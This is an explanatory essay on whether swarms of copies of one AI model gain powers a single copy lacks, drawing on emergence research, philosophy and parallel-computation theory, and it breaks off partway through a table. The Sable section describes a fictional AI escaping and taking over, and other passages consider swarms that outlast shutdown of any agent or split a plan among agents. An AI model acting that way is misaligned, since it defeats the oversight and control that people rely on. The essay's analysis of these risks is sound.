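# Do many copies of one AI model have powers that a single copy lacks?

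## What is the disagreement about?

A large language model is an AI program that reads and writes text, and a company that has trained one can run many copies of it at once. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets one copy, while a firm that wants to rewrite a large program or check a long list of security flaws may use hundreds or thousands of copies that exchange messages. People disagree about what the extra copies add. The more-of-the-same view is that a thousand copies produce more output sooner, but nothing that one copy could not have produced with enough time. The difference-in-kind view is that a group of copies can have abilities or dangers that none of its members has.

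Experiments can settle part of this. Another part comes from people using "copy", "software" and "new" in different senses, so the words come first.

### What a copy is

A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds to input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a computer program, but notes that most models today learn from data "rather than being explicitly programmed". The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers also count tokens to measure how much computation a job takes.

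Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a model runs. The program turns a token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through the weights, layer by layer. As it does so, it stores two more lists for that token in a cache, one that works as an index and one that holds the information. When the program processes a later token, it searches the cache and retrieves what is relevant. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

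An instance is one such running copy, the weights at work on a single conversation or task. Beckmann and Butlin call it a virtual instance to distinguish it from a physical instance, which is a chip running the model. The number of instances can differ from the number of chips, because one chip can serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation may get its successive replies from servers in New York, Texas and California. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the hardware or the abstract model.

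Each instance has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. OpenAI's definition, quoted in *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026), counts both input and output text. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI programs. It estimates that one representative member used about 25,300 tokens on fixed material before it saw any other member's post. Posts that the program had browsed but not stored did not affect what it wrote next.

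An agent is an instance that runs in a loop, sometimes for hours. It uses a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. The conventional program around it is the scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts as scaffold whatever is "fixed code rather than model output", which includes the standing instructions, the code that passes the model's requests to its tools and the code that extracts an answer. A swarm is many agents working at the same time on related tasks, usually with some way to exchange messages.

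### What two instances share

Two instances of one model have the same weights, so they share everything the model acquired in training, including its facts, skills, habits and blind spots. Each instance has its own context window and cache. They share tools, files or notes only if the scaffold gives both of them access.

Two instances can diverge even from identical starting instructions, because the program samples each token randomly. If one begins a proof with "Suppose not" and the other begins with "By induction", each opening stays in that instance's context and influences everything it writes afterward. An hour later, the two may have read different files and have different half-finished arguments.

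Instances also pass much less information to each other than a single instance passes from one moment to the next. Beckmann and Butlin work out the figures for Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta. When it predicts the token that follows the 101st, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, which makes about eight million numbers for a single token. Another instance normally receives none of these numbers, only a written message from which it has to reconstruct what it can.

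### Two claims that often travel together

People who are skeptical of swarms tend to make two claims together. The first is that ordinary software, run at large scale, explains how AI systems behave. The second is that parallelism, which means doing several computations at the same time whether or not they communicate, adds no new powers by itself.

Whether an AI model is more than ordinary software is a separate question from whether many copies of it have powers that a single copy lacks. A website that runs on three servers in three cities is ordinary software, but it can survive a fire that destroys any one of them, whereas a site on a single server could not. Someone can therefore accept that software explains everything about a group of machines and still think the group has properties its members lack. It is equally coherent to think that a trained model is quite unlike a conventional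 program, with abilities nobody designed, and that a second copy of it adds nothing.

The word "alone" matters in the claim about parallelism because a real swarm rarely consists only of parallel copies. Its members have separate memories and tools, and they coordinate, meaning that agents change what they do because of what other agents wrote or did. If such a swarm outperforms one instance, the cause may be the extra copies, the extra memory, the messages, or the larger amount of computation. A comparison that varies all of these at once cannot show which one made the difference.

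### Four meanings of "new power"

"New" is also ambiguous. In the strongest sense, a group has a new power if it can compute something that no single instance could, however long it ran and however many notes it kept. People who deny that copies add anything usually have this sense in mind.

In a weaker sense, many copies have a power that a single copy lacks if only the group can finish a task before a deadline. Suppose an instance needs an hour to check one file, and there are a thousand files. One instance would take about six weeks to check them all, while a thousand instances working at once would take an hour. The single instance could eventually produce the same result, but if an attacker will strike tomorrow, only the group can finish in time.

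The disagreement also concerns reliability. If a single attempt at a puzzle has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one success. That helps only if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true of copies with the same blind spots.

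Finally, a group may have a property that none of its members has, like the survival of the three-server website. A swarm might keep working after an operator shuts down any one agent. It might also carry out a plan with each agent holding only part of it. A lone instance could not gain either property with more time, because both by definition require several agents.

A person can easily accept one of these claims and deny another. *Are corporations superintelligent*, a short text on the EA Forum, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, because the task splits into many pieces that one person can handle. It adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. Anyone who agrees with both points accepts that a group can meet deadlines that no member could meet, but denies that enough ordinary thinkers can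 match an extraordinary one.

Even the power to meet deadlines has a limit, because extra instances can't shorten a task's critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. *How large of an army could you make*, a forum post about copies of future AI, compares a billion people who have one second to solve a mathematical Olympiad problem with one person who has a billion seconds, or about 31 years. The total thinking time is the same, but the billion people have no chance, while the single person should find it easy.

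### Would a million copies offer more than one?

The same post estimates that by 2050 the hardware used to train a human-level AI could then run about a million copies of it, each at a hundred times human speed. One reader objected that each human learns from a tiny and unique part of all there is to learn, whereas copies of one AI have all learned from nearly the same data. The reader argued that the copies would therefore think alike and be no more creative than a single AI with more bandwidth.

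The reply conceded that this was a good point but gave three reasons not to worry about it. First, a million copies of one ordinary person would get a great deal done. Second, a model that has learned from billions of people may contain many of their ways of thinking. Third, the copies could develop different perspectives if each had an external memory to read and write and learned from different data and different parts of the problem.

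Not all of these answers count against the objection. On the more-of-the-same view, a million copies would also be expected to get a lot done. A single instance could also draw on the variety inside the model by trying one way of thinking after another. Only divergence might give a group something that a single instance lacks, and this would come more from separate memories and experiences than from the number of copies.

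devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, makes a bolder case for large numbers. The post starts from Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. One such chip generates about 2,000 tokens a second. If an instance needs 40 tokens a second to be useful, each chip supports 50 instances and the cluster 1.2 million. Assume similar ratios for the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, and its developer could run about a million of them on the day that training ends. One of them replaces one worker and poses little risk, in devrandom's view, but a million might together amount to a superintelligence.

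Identical weights are central to that argument. devrandom expects copies to collaborate better than people do, because each can understand what another writes and because a fine-tune (a round of additional training) can be applied to all of them at once. A surgeon who learns a new technique, by contrast, cannot transfer it directly to every other surgeon.

Commenters disputed both halves. One remarked that a programmer can fail to understand code he wrote the night before, once he has forgotten the thinking behind it, and expected language models to have the same trouble with each other's text. Another compared the copies to 1.6 million identical twins, all with the same weaknesses. A third argued that intelligence so far does not "stack", so a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 would not equal some much later model. They would resemble a human organisation, which can do far more work than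 one person without being much smarter. On fine-tuning, though, devrandom's side has the stronger argument. The copies can send the few hard lessons to one place, where the developer trains a single update and distributes it, so there is no need to merge a million separate sets of changes. But this advantage comes from changing the weights, so it doesn't settle what a group of copies can do with the weights it already has.

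### Bostrom's three forms

Much of this discussion draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*.

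The standard for collective superintelligence is very high. Existing companies and scientific communities also count as current cognitive systems, so a swarm that outperforms one instance, or one expert, is still far below it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book *Superintelligence*, notes that collectiveness, unlike speed and quality, looks like a means of becoming faster or better. It argues that a sufficiently fast single mind could do at least as well as a comparable collective, because it does not have to split up the task and needs less communication. The guide considers one counterexample, that groups contain a diversity of knowledge and approaches, and replies that a fast single system could use varied approaches at different times.

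That answer is fairly persuasive about abstract ability. But it doesn't address properties that a group has only because it has several members, and it helps little in practice when the thousand slower copies exist and the single fast mind does not. Bostrom thought the three forms differ in direct reach, because each is good at different tasks, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others.

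### Sable, and whether its instances would agree

The answer matters for assessing catastrophic risk. If many copies can only do more of what one copy can do, a developer can learn most of what ten thousand are capable of by testing one thoroughly, although the added volume can itself cause harm. If groups have powers that single copies lack, a group could be dangerous even when the developer has tested every copy and found it harmless.

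The best-known story about a fleet of AI copies is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the story, a fictional company called Galvanic runs a new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. Sable produces more than a trillion units of thought in that time, which would take a person fourteen thousand years at one word per unit. It later escapes and takes over.

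In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI called Sable that obeys a "parallel scaling law": it performs better the more machines it runs on. They liken it to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", as opposed to 200,000 people in conversation, though readers often picture copies conferring with one another. AI in Context gives these passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its notes on a video it made retelling the story. In the video, Sable runs as many separate copies, a change AI in Context made because that is closer to how current models work. The book therefore assumes that more hardware makes one mind better, while the video assumes that a swarm of separate instances would be dangerous enough. Experiments on today's swarms bear directly on the video's Sable and only loosely on the book's.

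In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier complains that it assumes a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and says very little about how such an AI would come about. She notes that other forecasters expect several competing AIs that grow more capable over years, with plenty of chances for people to catch them misbehaving. In the online argument about the book, she also asked why anyone should expect all the instances of Sable to stay aligned with each other throughout a takeover. If they might not, one instance could expose another, and an operator could set some to watch the rest.

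Shared weights are the obvious reason to expect copies to have the same goals, and Bostrom listed well-aligned goals among the likely results of duplicating a digital mind. There is some evidence for this. Beckmann and Butlin discuss cases in which additional training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave a model a broadly "evil" character that appeared in unrelated conversations. Every instance with those weights would have the same tendency. But they also cite work in which prompts alone radically changed a model's behaviour, and prompts can differ between instances. So an aim that training has put into the weights will probably appear in every copy, while one that an instance picks up from its instructions, notes or messages may stay with that instance unless something passes it on. Collier's question has least force against the book's Sable, whose 200,000 brains share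 their memories, and most against a swarm of separate copies, which companies can run now.

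## Does "it is only software" explain what AI systems do?

Someone who calls an AI system "only software" may mean that it runs on ordinary computers, or that programmers wrote its behaviour line by line, as they would for a payroll program. They could also mean that the scaffold does the clever part while the model just supplies text, or that we don't need to talk about an AI's goals and plans because a description of the code already covers everything. These four claims need different evidence, and proving the easiest one doesn't support the others.

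The claim about computers is the easiest to assess, and it is true. Every step an instance takes is arithmetic on stored numbers, and the same chips could run a weather forecast. People can accept this and still worry about swarms.

Engineers write the programs that train and run a model, but nobody writes the rules that its weights encode after training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add, using the same data and settings but a different random seed for each run. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly got the longer sums right and one that mostly failed, even though the code was the same for both.

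The developers still chose the training data and the goal, so they helped shape the result. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note that people train a model towards a target behaviour, whereas nobody set out to produce the electrical properties of quartz. They class language models with organisms and economies, whose structure comes largely from a complex environment. For a language model, that environment is mostly text written by people other than its developers.

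### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The idea that a machine can do only what its programmers put into it is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

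The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies of varying strength. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines Lovelace knew gave her no reason to expect originality, but this does not prove that no machine could be original. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. That would include an original one if such a machine is possible, which this argument does not show.

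Some people restate the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He didn't expect this to silence a critic, and it shouldn't, since a careless person can be surprised by even a simple machine. His better reply was that the objection rests on a false assumption, that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. Working out consequences takes effort, and a machine that does the work can produce something its programmer did not know.

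Turing, for example, had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Software can therefore be nothing but computation and still surprise people, even when somebody wrote it in the conventional way.

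Turing's discussion of learning machines comes closest to present-day AI. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He wrote that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which makes Lovelace's view look strange. He also addressed the apparent paradox of a machine that learns although fixed rules govern it. He replied that learning changes only lesser rules, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States. A language model fits this description quite closely, because training changes its numbers but not the program that multiplies them.

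### From the parts to the whole

A sceptic can drop the claim about programmers and argue instead that if each step is ordinary arithmetic, then a very large number of steps is just a lot of ordinary arithmetic. The physicist Philip Anderson examined the same kind of argument in physics in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can use them to work out what large collections of matter will do. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some materials carry current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone explained it.

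Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back, turning the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, follows the same physical laws as the other two but doesn't flip, so a molecule that spirals in one direction stays that way.

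Assuming that a whole must share the limits of its parts is the fallacy of composition. A chess program can be good at chess even though no single instruction in it is. But a conclusion based on this fallacy may still be true for other reasons. For example, a thousand pocket calculators on a shelf have no power that one calculator lacks, except that they can do more sums in a given time.

Anderson's examples also suggest that a group needs interaction between its members, as well as size, to gain new powers. When chemists make sugar without the help of living things, they get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules on average, and this balance holds however many free molecules there are. In a crystal, the atoms hold one another in fixed positions, so the crystal responds to a push as a single body. Instances that never communicate are more like the free molecules, and only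 instances that influence each other could be like the crystal. Turing made a similar comparison with an atomic pile, in which the disturbance from a stray neutron dies away unless the pile is big enough for it to keep growing. He said this was not a convincing argument, and Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex biological or cultural ones.

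The sceptic is right that a swarm would contain nothing besides computation, even if it did something remarkable, just as a superconductor contains nothing besides its atoms and electrons. People who infer a special ingredient from surprising behaviour make a different mistake from the sceptic's.

To recognise a new property of the whole, Krakauer and colleagues look for a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and mass to predict how it flows, without following any molecule. By this standard, a swarm of AI agents would have an emergent property if someone could predict its behaviour from a few facts about the group, such as how many agents are pursuing each idea, without reading every agent's context. An impressive result from the group would not be enough, because Krakauer and colleagues also want to see the local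 mechanism that produces the pattern. In an ant colony, for instance, the ants find food efficiently because each one responds to chemical traces that others have left. Krakauer and colleagues do not require the property to appear suddenly.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

AI researchers mostly used Anderson's idea in a different sense, and their debate centred on suddenness. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) quotes a definition rooted in his essay, that emergence is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic was a prominent example. Krakauer and colleagues cite figures for three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters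 (the numbers that make up the weights) scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

Developers have sometimes been wrong about why a model failed at a task. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training method might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test without a major change in architecture.

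*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's average error per token falls smoothly as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly as N grows. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the chance of getting credit is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50 to 90 percent lifts the score from 3 to 59 percent, so on a graph the ability seems to appear suddenly.

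Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 and its relatives. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. When they asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92 percent of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable cut-off for success. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quoted Schaeffer as saying there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". He and his colleagues were more careful in the paper, writing that nothing in it ruled out emergent abilities in language models.

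Some jumps remained after the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two broad multiple-choice exams. Performance began to rise sharply once the error on ordinary text fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

Later work has complicated both positions. Zhao and colleagues' models trained to add still fell into two clusters when all-or-nothing marks were replaced with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring could not be the whole explanation. But the chance that a training run would succeed rose gradually with model size, so a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a dramatic jump even though the odds had shifted gradually. They found a similar split across 80 runs in which they reset the last layers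 of Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, and trained it again. Those clusters differed largely in whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a modest new ability.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten models of each size trained from different random starts. On a test of repeating a pattern, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some of the smaller ones never did. The ability appeared abruptly, when several attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) learned to select the right ones. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the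 jump, most of the missing performance appeared. The result shows that real jumps happen, but the models are tiny and the tasks simple, so it doesn't show how common jumps are in large models.

Particular abilities are still difficult to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that extrapolating performance remains difficult even with carefully built measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) says it is still contested whether abilities appear suddenly. The most reasonable reading is that the scoring method explains many of the original examples of sudden abilities, but that some abilities do arrive abruptly in a given training run, at a point that depends partly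 on chance.

None of this shows that extra copies bring new abilities, because a larger model has different weights, while a second instance has the same ones. But the lesson about scoring also applies to swarms. Suppose a job has 20 parts, all of which must be right, and agents who check each other's work raise the reliability of each part from 90 to 99 percent. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds rises from 12 to 82 percent. A pass-or-fail test would make this look like a new power, although the reliability of each part rose by only nine percentage points. The difference would still matter to someone who needed the whole job done.

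### Are goals and plans dispensable?

If an engineer could trace every calculation in a system, would it still be useful to say that the system is trying to do something? In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways that a person playing chess against a computer can predict its next move. On the physical stance, the player traces the machine's electrical state, which would work in principle but be "a pointless and herculean labor". On the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. On the intentional stance, the player asks what a rational opponent would do, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning.

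Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, meaning from knowledge of how the program was designed to work. A human opponent did better to treat the machine as if it wanted to win. The same person could still examine the program to redesign it, or the circuits to repair them, without contradiction. So "it is only running code" and "it is after your queen" can both be good descriptions of one machine. Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helped people predict what it would do, not that it really had them.

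In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, Engel (1995) objected to Dennett's later attempt to ground beliefs in "patterns", which he considered too weak and indeterminate to account for the intuition that minds are real. He also complained that Dennett avoided explaining how the intentional level relates to the physical one. These objections matter more to someone asking whether an AI truly has goals than to an operator predicting what it will do next. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post that applies Dennett's ideas to AI safety, recommends that people stop debating whether future systems will "be agents".

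A useful way to choose between descriptions of a swarm is to see which best predicts its behavior. Suppose an operator blocks the agents' usual route to a file they need. Someone who knows the agents' goal will expect them to look for another route, while someone who knows only the scheduling code will not. Attributing one goal to the whole swarm is a further step, which would be justified if that goal predicted events better than a separate goal for each agent. It would not be justified if the agents kept undoing each other's work. Someone with unlimited time could in principle trace the calculations and predict the swarm's behavior without referring to goals, but nobody who has to supervise a swarm has that much time.

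### How much of the work does the scaffold do?

An experiment can settle whether the scaffold does the clever part, at least for a particular task. Suppose a swarm is searching the thousand files for security flaws. Conventional code keeps the files in a queue and hands the next one to whichever agent is free. It locks a file while one agent edits it, so that another can't overwrite the changes. It stores the findings, which would otherwise be lost when an agent's context window fills up. If an agent crashes, the code returns its file to the queue. Programmers used all these techniques long before language models existed.

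The model does the rest. It reads the code in a file, guesses where a flaw might be, writes an input that should trigger it and interprets what happens. It also decides what to tell the other agents. Some cases fall in between, as when an agent writes a search script halfway through the job, which the scaffold then runs on every file. The script is ordinary code, but it counts as the model's work because it was not part of the fixed program at the start.

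Some of the swarm's group abilities clearly come from the scaffold. For example, the queue and the retries let the swarm survive the loss of an agent, and they would work just as well if the workers were simple scripts. The scaffold doesn't explain as clearly how the swarm could find a kind of flaw that nobody has described before.

To measure the two contributions, an experimenter could swap the workers while keeping the scaffold (the queue, tools, instructions, time limit and number of workers) the same. One set of runs would use the original model, another a weaker model, and a third scripted workers, such as a conventional scanner that flags known dangerous patterns. The experimenter would plant known flaws in the files beforehand and repeat each run several times, because the models' output is partly random. Counting the flaws found would be better than recording a single pass-or-fail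 result, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave.

The scaffold explanation would be right for that task if the scripted workers found nearly as many flaws as the original model, and wrong if they found almost none. A poor result from the weaker model would be harder to interpret, because someone may have tuned the instructions to the original model. The weaker model might identify the flaws but report them in a format that the scaffold can't read, so the experimenter should check for that first.

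The credit may not divide into neat percentages for the code and the model. Suppose the experimenter also runs both models without the queue and the shared storage. The strong model finds 80 of 100 planted flaws with the full scaffold and 50 without it, while the weak model finds 30 and 20. The scaffold then helps the strong model find 30 more flaws but the weak one only 10 more. Part of the result comes from the combination of code and model, so crediting that part to either one would be arbitrary.

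The swap would also not change the number of instances. A single strong instance might find the same 80 flaws if it had the same queue and storage and much more time.

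## Can many instances compute anything that one could not, given enough time?

Given enough time, one machine can imitate many by doing a little of each machine's work in turn and repeating the cycle. It can therefore eventually compute anything that a thousand machines can. This is the best argument for the view that many copies are just more of the same.

Programmers routinely use a version of the argument. *Multithreaded Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, uses three keywords (parallel, spawn and sync) to mark which parts of a program may run at the same time. Deleting those keywords leaves a program that solves the same problem one step at a time.

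*Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) shows that if a polynomial number of processors can solve a problem in polynomial time, so can a single processor. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. For example, if n² processors each take n³ steps, one processor can do all their work in about n⁵ steps, which is much slower but still a fixed power of n.

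### Imitating a swarm that exchanges messages

A swarm looks harder to imitate than a set of separate calculations, because its agents influence each other. Suppose agents A, B and C are searching a program for security flaws and posting what they find on a shared message board. In each round, every agent reads the board, does some work and may post a message. One machine can reproduce this as follows:

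1. It stores the complete context of each agent in a file, along with a copy of the message board.
2. It loads A's context, adds the board as it stood at the start of the round, and runs the model until A has finished its work for the round. It then saves A's new context and sets aside anything A posted.
3. It does the same for B and C, and shows both of them the old board. In the real swarm B was working at the same moment as A, so B must not see A's new message yet.
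4. It adds all the new messages to the board and begins the next round.

Without the delay in posting, the imitated C would react to discoveries that the real C had not yet read about, and the imitation would diverge from the original. In each cycle of the idealised parallel computer that Greenlaw and colleagues describe, all the processors likewise read from shared memory, then calculate, and write only at the end.

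Real agents don't work in synchronized rounds, but the machine can keep a simulated clock for each agent, always run the one whose clock is furthest behind, and deliver each message at the right simulated time. It can also reproduce the agents' randomness by drawing each token with the same probabilities, which makes every possible outcome as likely in the simulation as in the swarm.

A single machine needs little storage to imitate many agents. A thousand agents with 100,000 tokens of context each have 100 million tokens in total, or roughly 400 megabytes of text, which fits on a phone. But the imitation is slow, because the machine has to take the agents' turns one after another. If a thousand agents work for a hundred rounds, it must take 100,000 turns.

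### How much time do extra workers save?

Let W be the total work in a job, measured as the number of steps one worker would need, and let D be the length of its critical path. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved in 1974 that p workers can finish the job in a time T that satisfies

T ≤ (W − D)/p + D.

The bound follows from adding up the time each round takes. With unlimited workers, the job takes D rounds and W steps in total. With only p workers, a round of s steps takes s/p units of time, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most (p − 1)/p to each round, so the total is at most W/p + D(p − 1)/p, which equals the bound above.

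If a job has 1,000 steps and a critical path of 50, ten workers need at least 100 time steps, because they can do only ten steps at a time, and at most 950/10 + 50 = 145. A hundred workers need at most 59, and a thousand or a million need 50. Going from one worker to ten makes the job about seven times faster, while going from ten to a million makes it less than three times faster.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about jobs that consist of a serial part and a part that divides perfectly. If the serial part takes a share σ of the time on one machine, p machines speed up the whole job by a factor of 1/(σ + (1 − σ)/p), which cannot exceed 1/σ. A serial share of 5 percent therefore caps the speed-up at 20 times. The 1,000-step job has the same cap, because its critical path is 5 percent of its work.

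*Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a programmer's blog post, illustrates Amdahl's law with cookies that take ten minutes to shape and ten to bake. Ten people can shape them in one minute, cutting the total from 20 minutes to 11, but even a million people could not get it below ten, because the baking takes just as long.

The cap applies to a job of fixed size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. Suppose the serial part of a job takes 5 percent of the time on a machine with a thousand processors, and all of them are busy the rest of the time. One processor would need about 950 times as long to do the same job. So many copies may be very effective when the job grows from checking ten files to checking a thousand, even if they do little to speed up fixing one bug.

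Brent's bound is also optimistic, because he ignored the time that processors spend fetching data, storing results and communicating. The blog post uses a formula by the computer scientist Neil Gunther that adds a delay for every pair of workers. The programmer estimated these delays for his own work, in which he switches his attention between AI agents. The formula predicts that he would work 2.29 times as fast with four agents as with one, but only 2.20 times as fast with eight, which he did not try.

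### Problems that resist parallel work

Different methods for the same problem can have critical paths of very different lengths. Greenlaw and colleagues use sorting as an example. The obvious way to sort a list with many processors is to have each one sort a part, then merge the sorted parts in pairs. But a single processor has to do the last merge, which involves the whole list, so adding processors soon stops helping.

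One method sorts n items using n² processors, one for every pair of items. All the processors compare their pairs in a single step. An item's place in the sorted list depends only on how many other items rank below it, and the processors can count these by adding the results in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. For a thousand items, this takes a million processors but only about ten rounds of addition.

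Computer scientists call the class of problems that allow this kind of speed-up NC, or Nick's Class, after Nick Pippenger, who studied them. A problem of size n is in NC if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. The logarithm grows very slowly. For a million items it is about 20, and its square is about 400. The class P contains every problem that one processor can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in NC is also in P, by the imitation argument, but does every problem in P have such a fast parallel solution?

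Most experts think that some problems in P, the class of problems one computer can solve in polynomial time, have no fast parallel method. The likeliest examples are the P-complete problems, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. The standard example is working out the final output of a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates from its inputs. The natural approach is to evaluate the gates in order, since each gate's output depends on what feeds into it. Two practical P-complete problems are linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, and finding the largest flow that a network of pipes can carry.

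In 1995 nobody had proved that any problem in P lacks a fast parallel solution, and Greenlaw and colleagues relied on indirect evidence that some do. The best method they knew of for speeding up an arbitrary computation reduces T steps to about √T. Ignoring constant factors, it would cut a million steps to a thousand, but it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ processors, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) still had to assume that some problems in P are inherently serial.

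Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November 2026. The proofs show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. This result concerns the total amount of work, so it doesn't settle how much of the work in a P-complete problem can happen at once.

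P-completeness also matters less in practice than it might seem, because it describes the general problem and particular cases can be easier. The flow problem, for instance, has a fast parallel solution if every pipe has a capacity of zero or one. If a swarm's task looks serial, finding an easier version of it may help more than adding agents.

### What can a language model compute?

The imitation argument treats each worker as a general-purpose computer, but a language model is more restricted. It predicts each token using a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how this affects the computational power of transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

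Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC⁰, a small class within NC. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. If standard conjectures are right, some simple tasks lie outside this class, such as following a ball hidden under one of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, or deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another in a network of one-way streets.

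A model can escape this limit by writing intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It reads each token it has written, so every new token adds a pass through all the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most a little more, and no known example of a problem where it helps |
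| About n | Tasks that require tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

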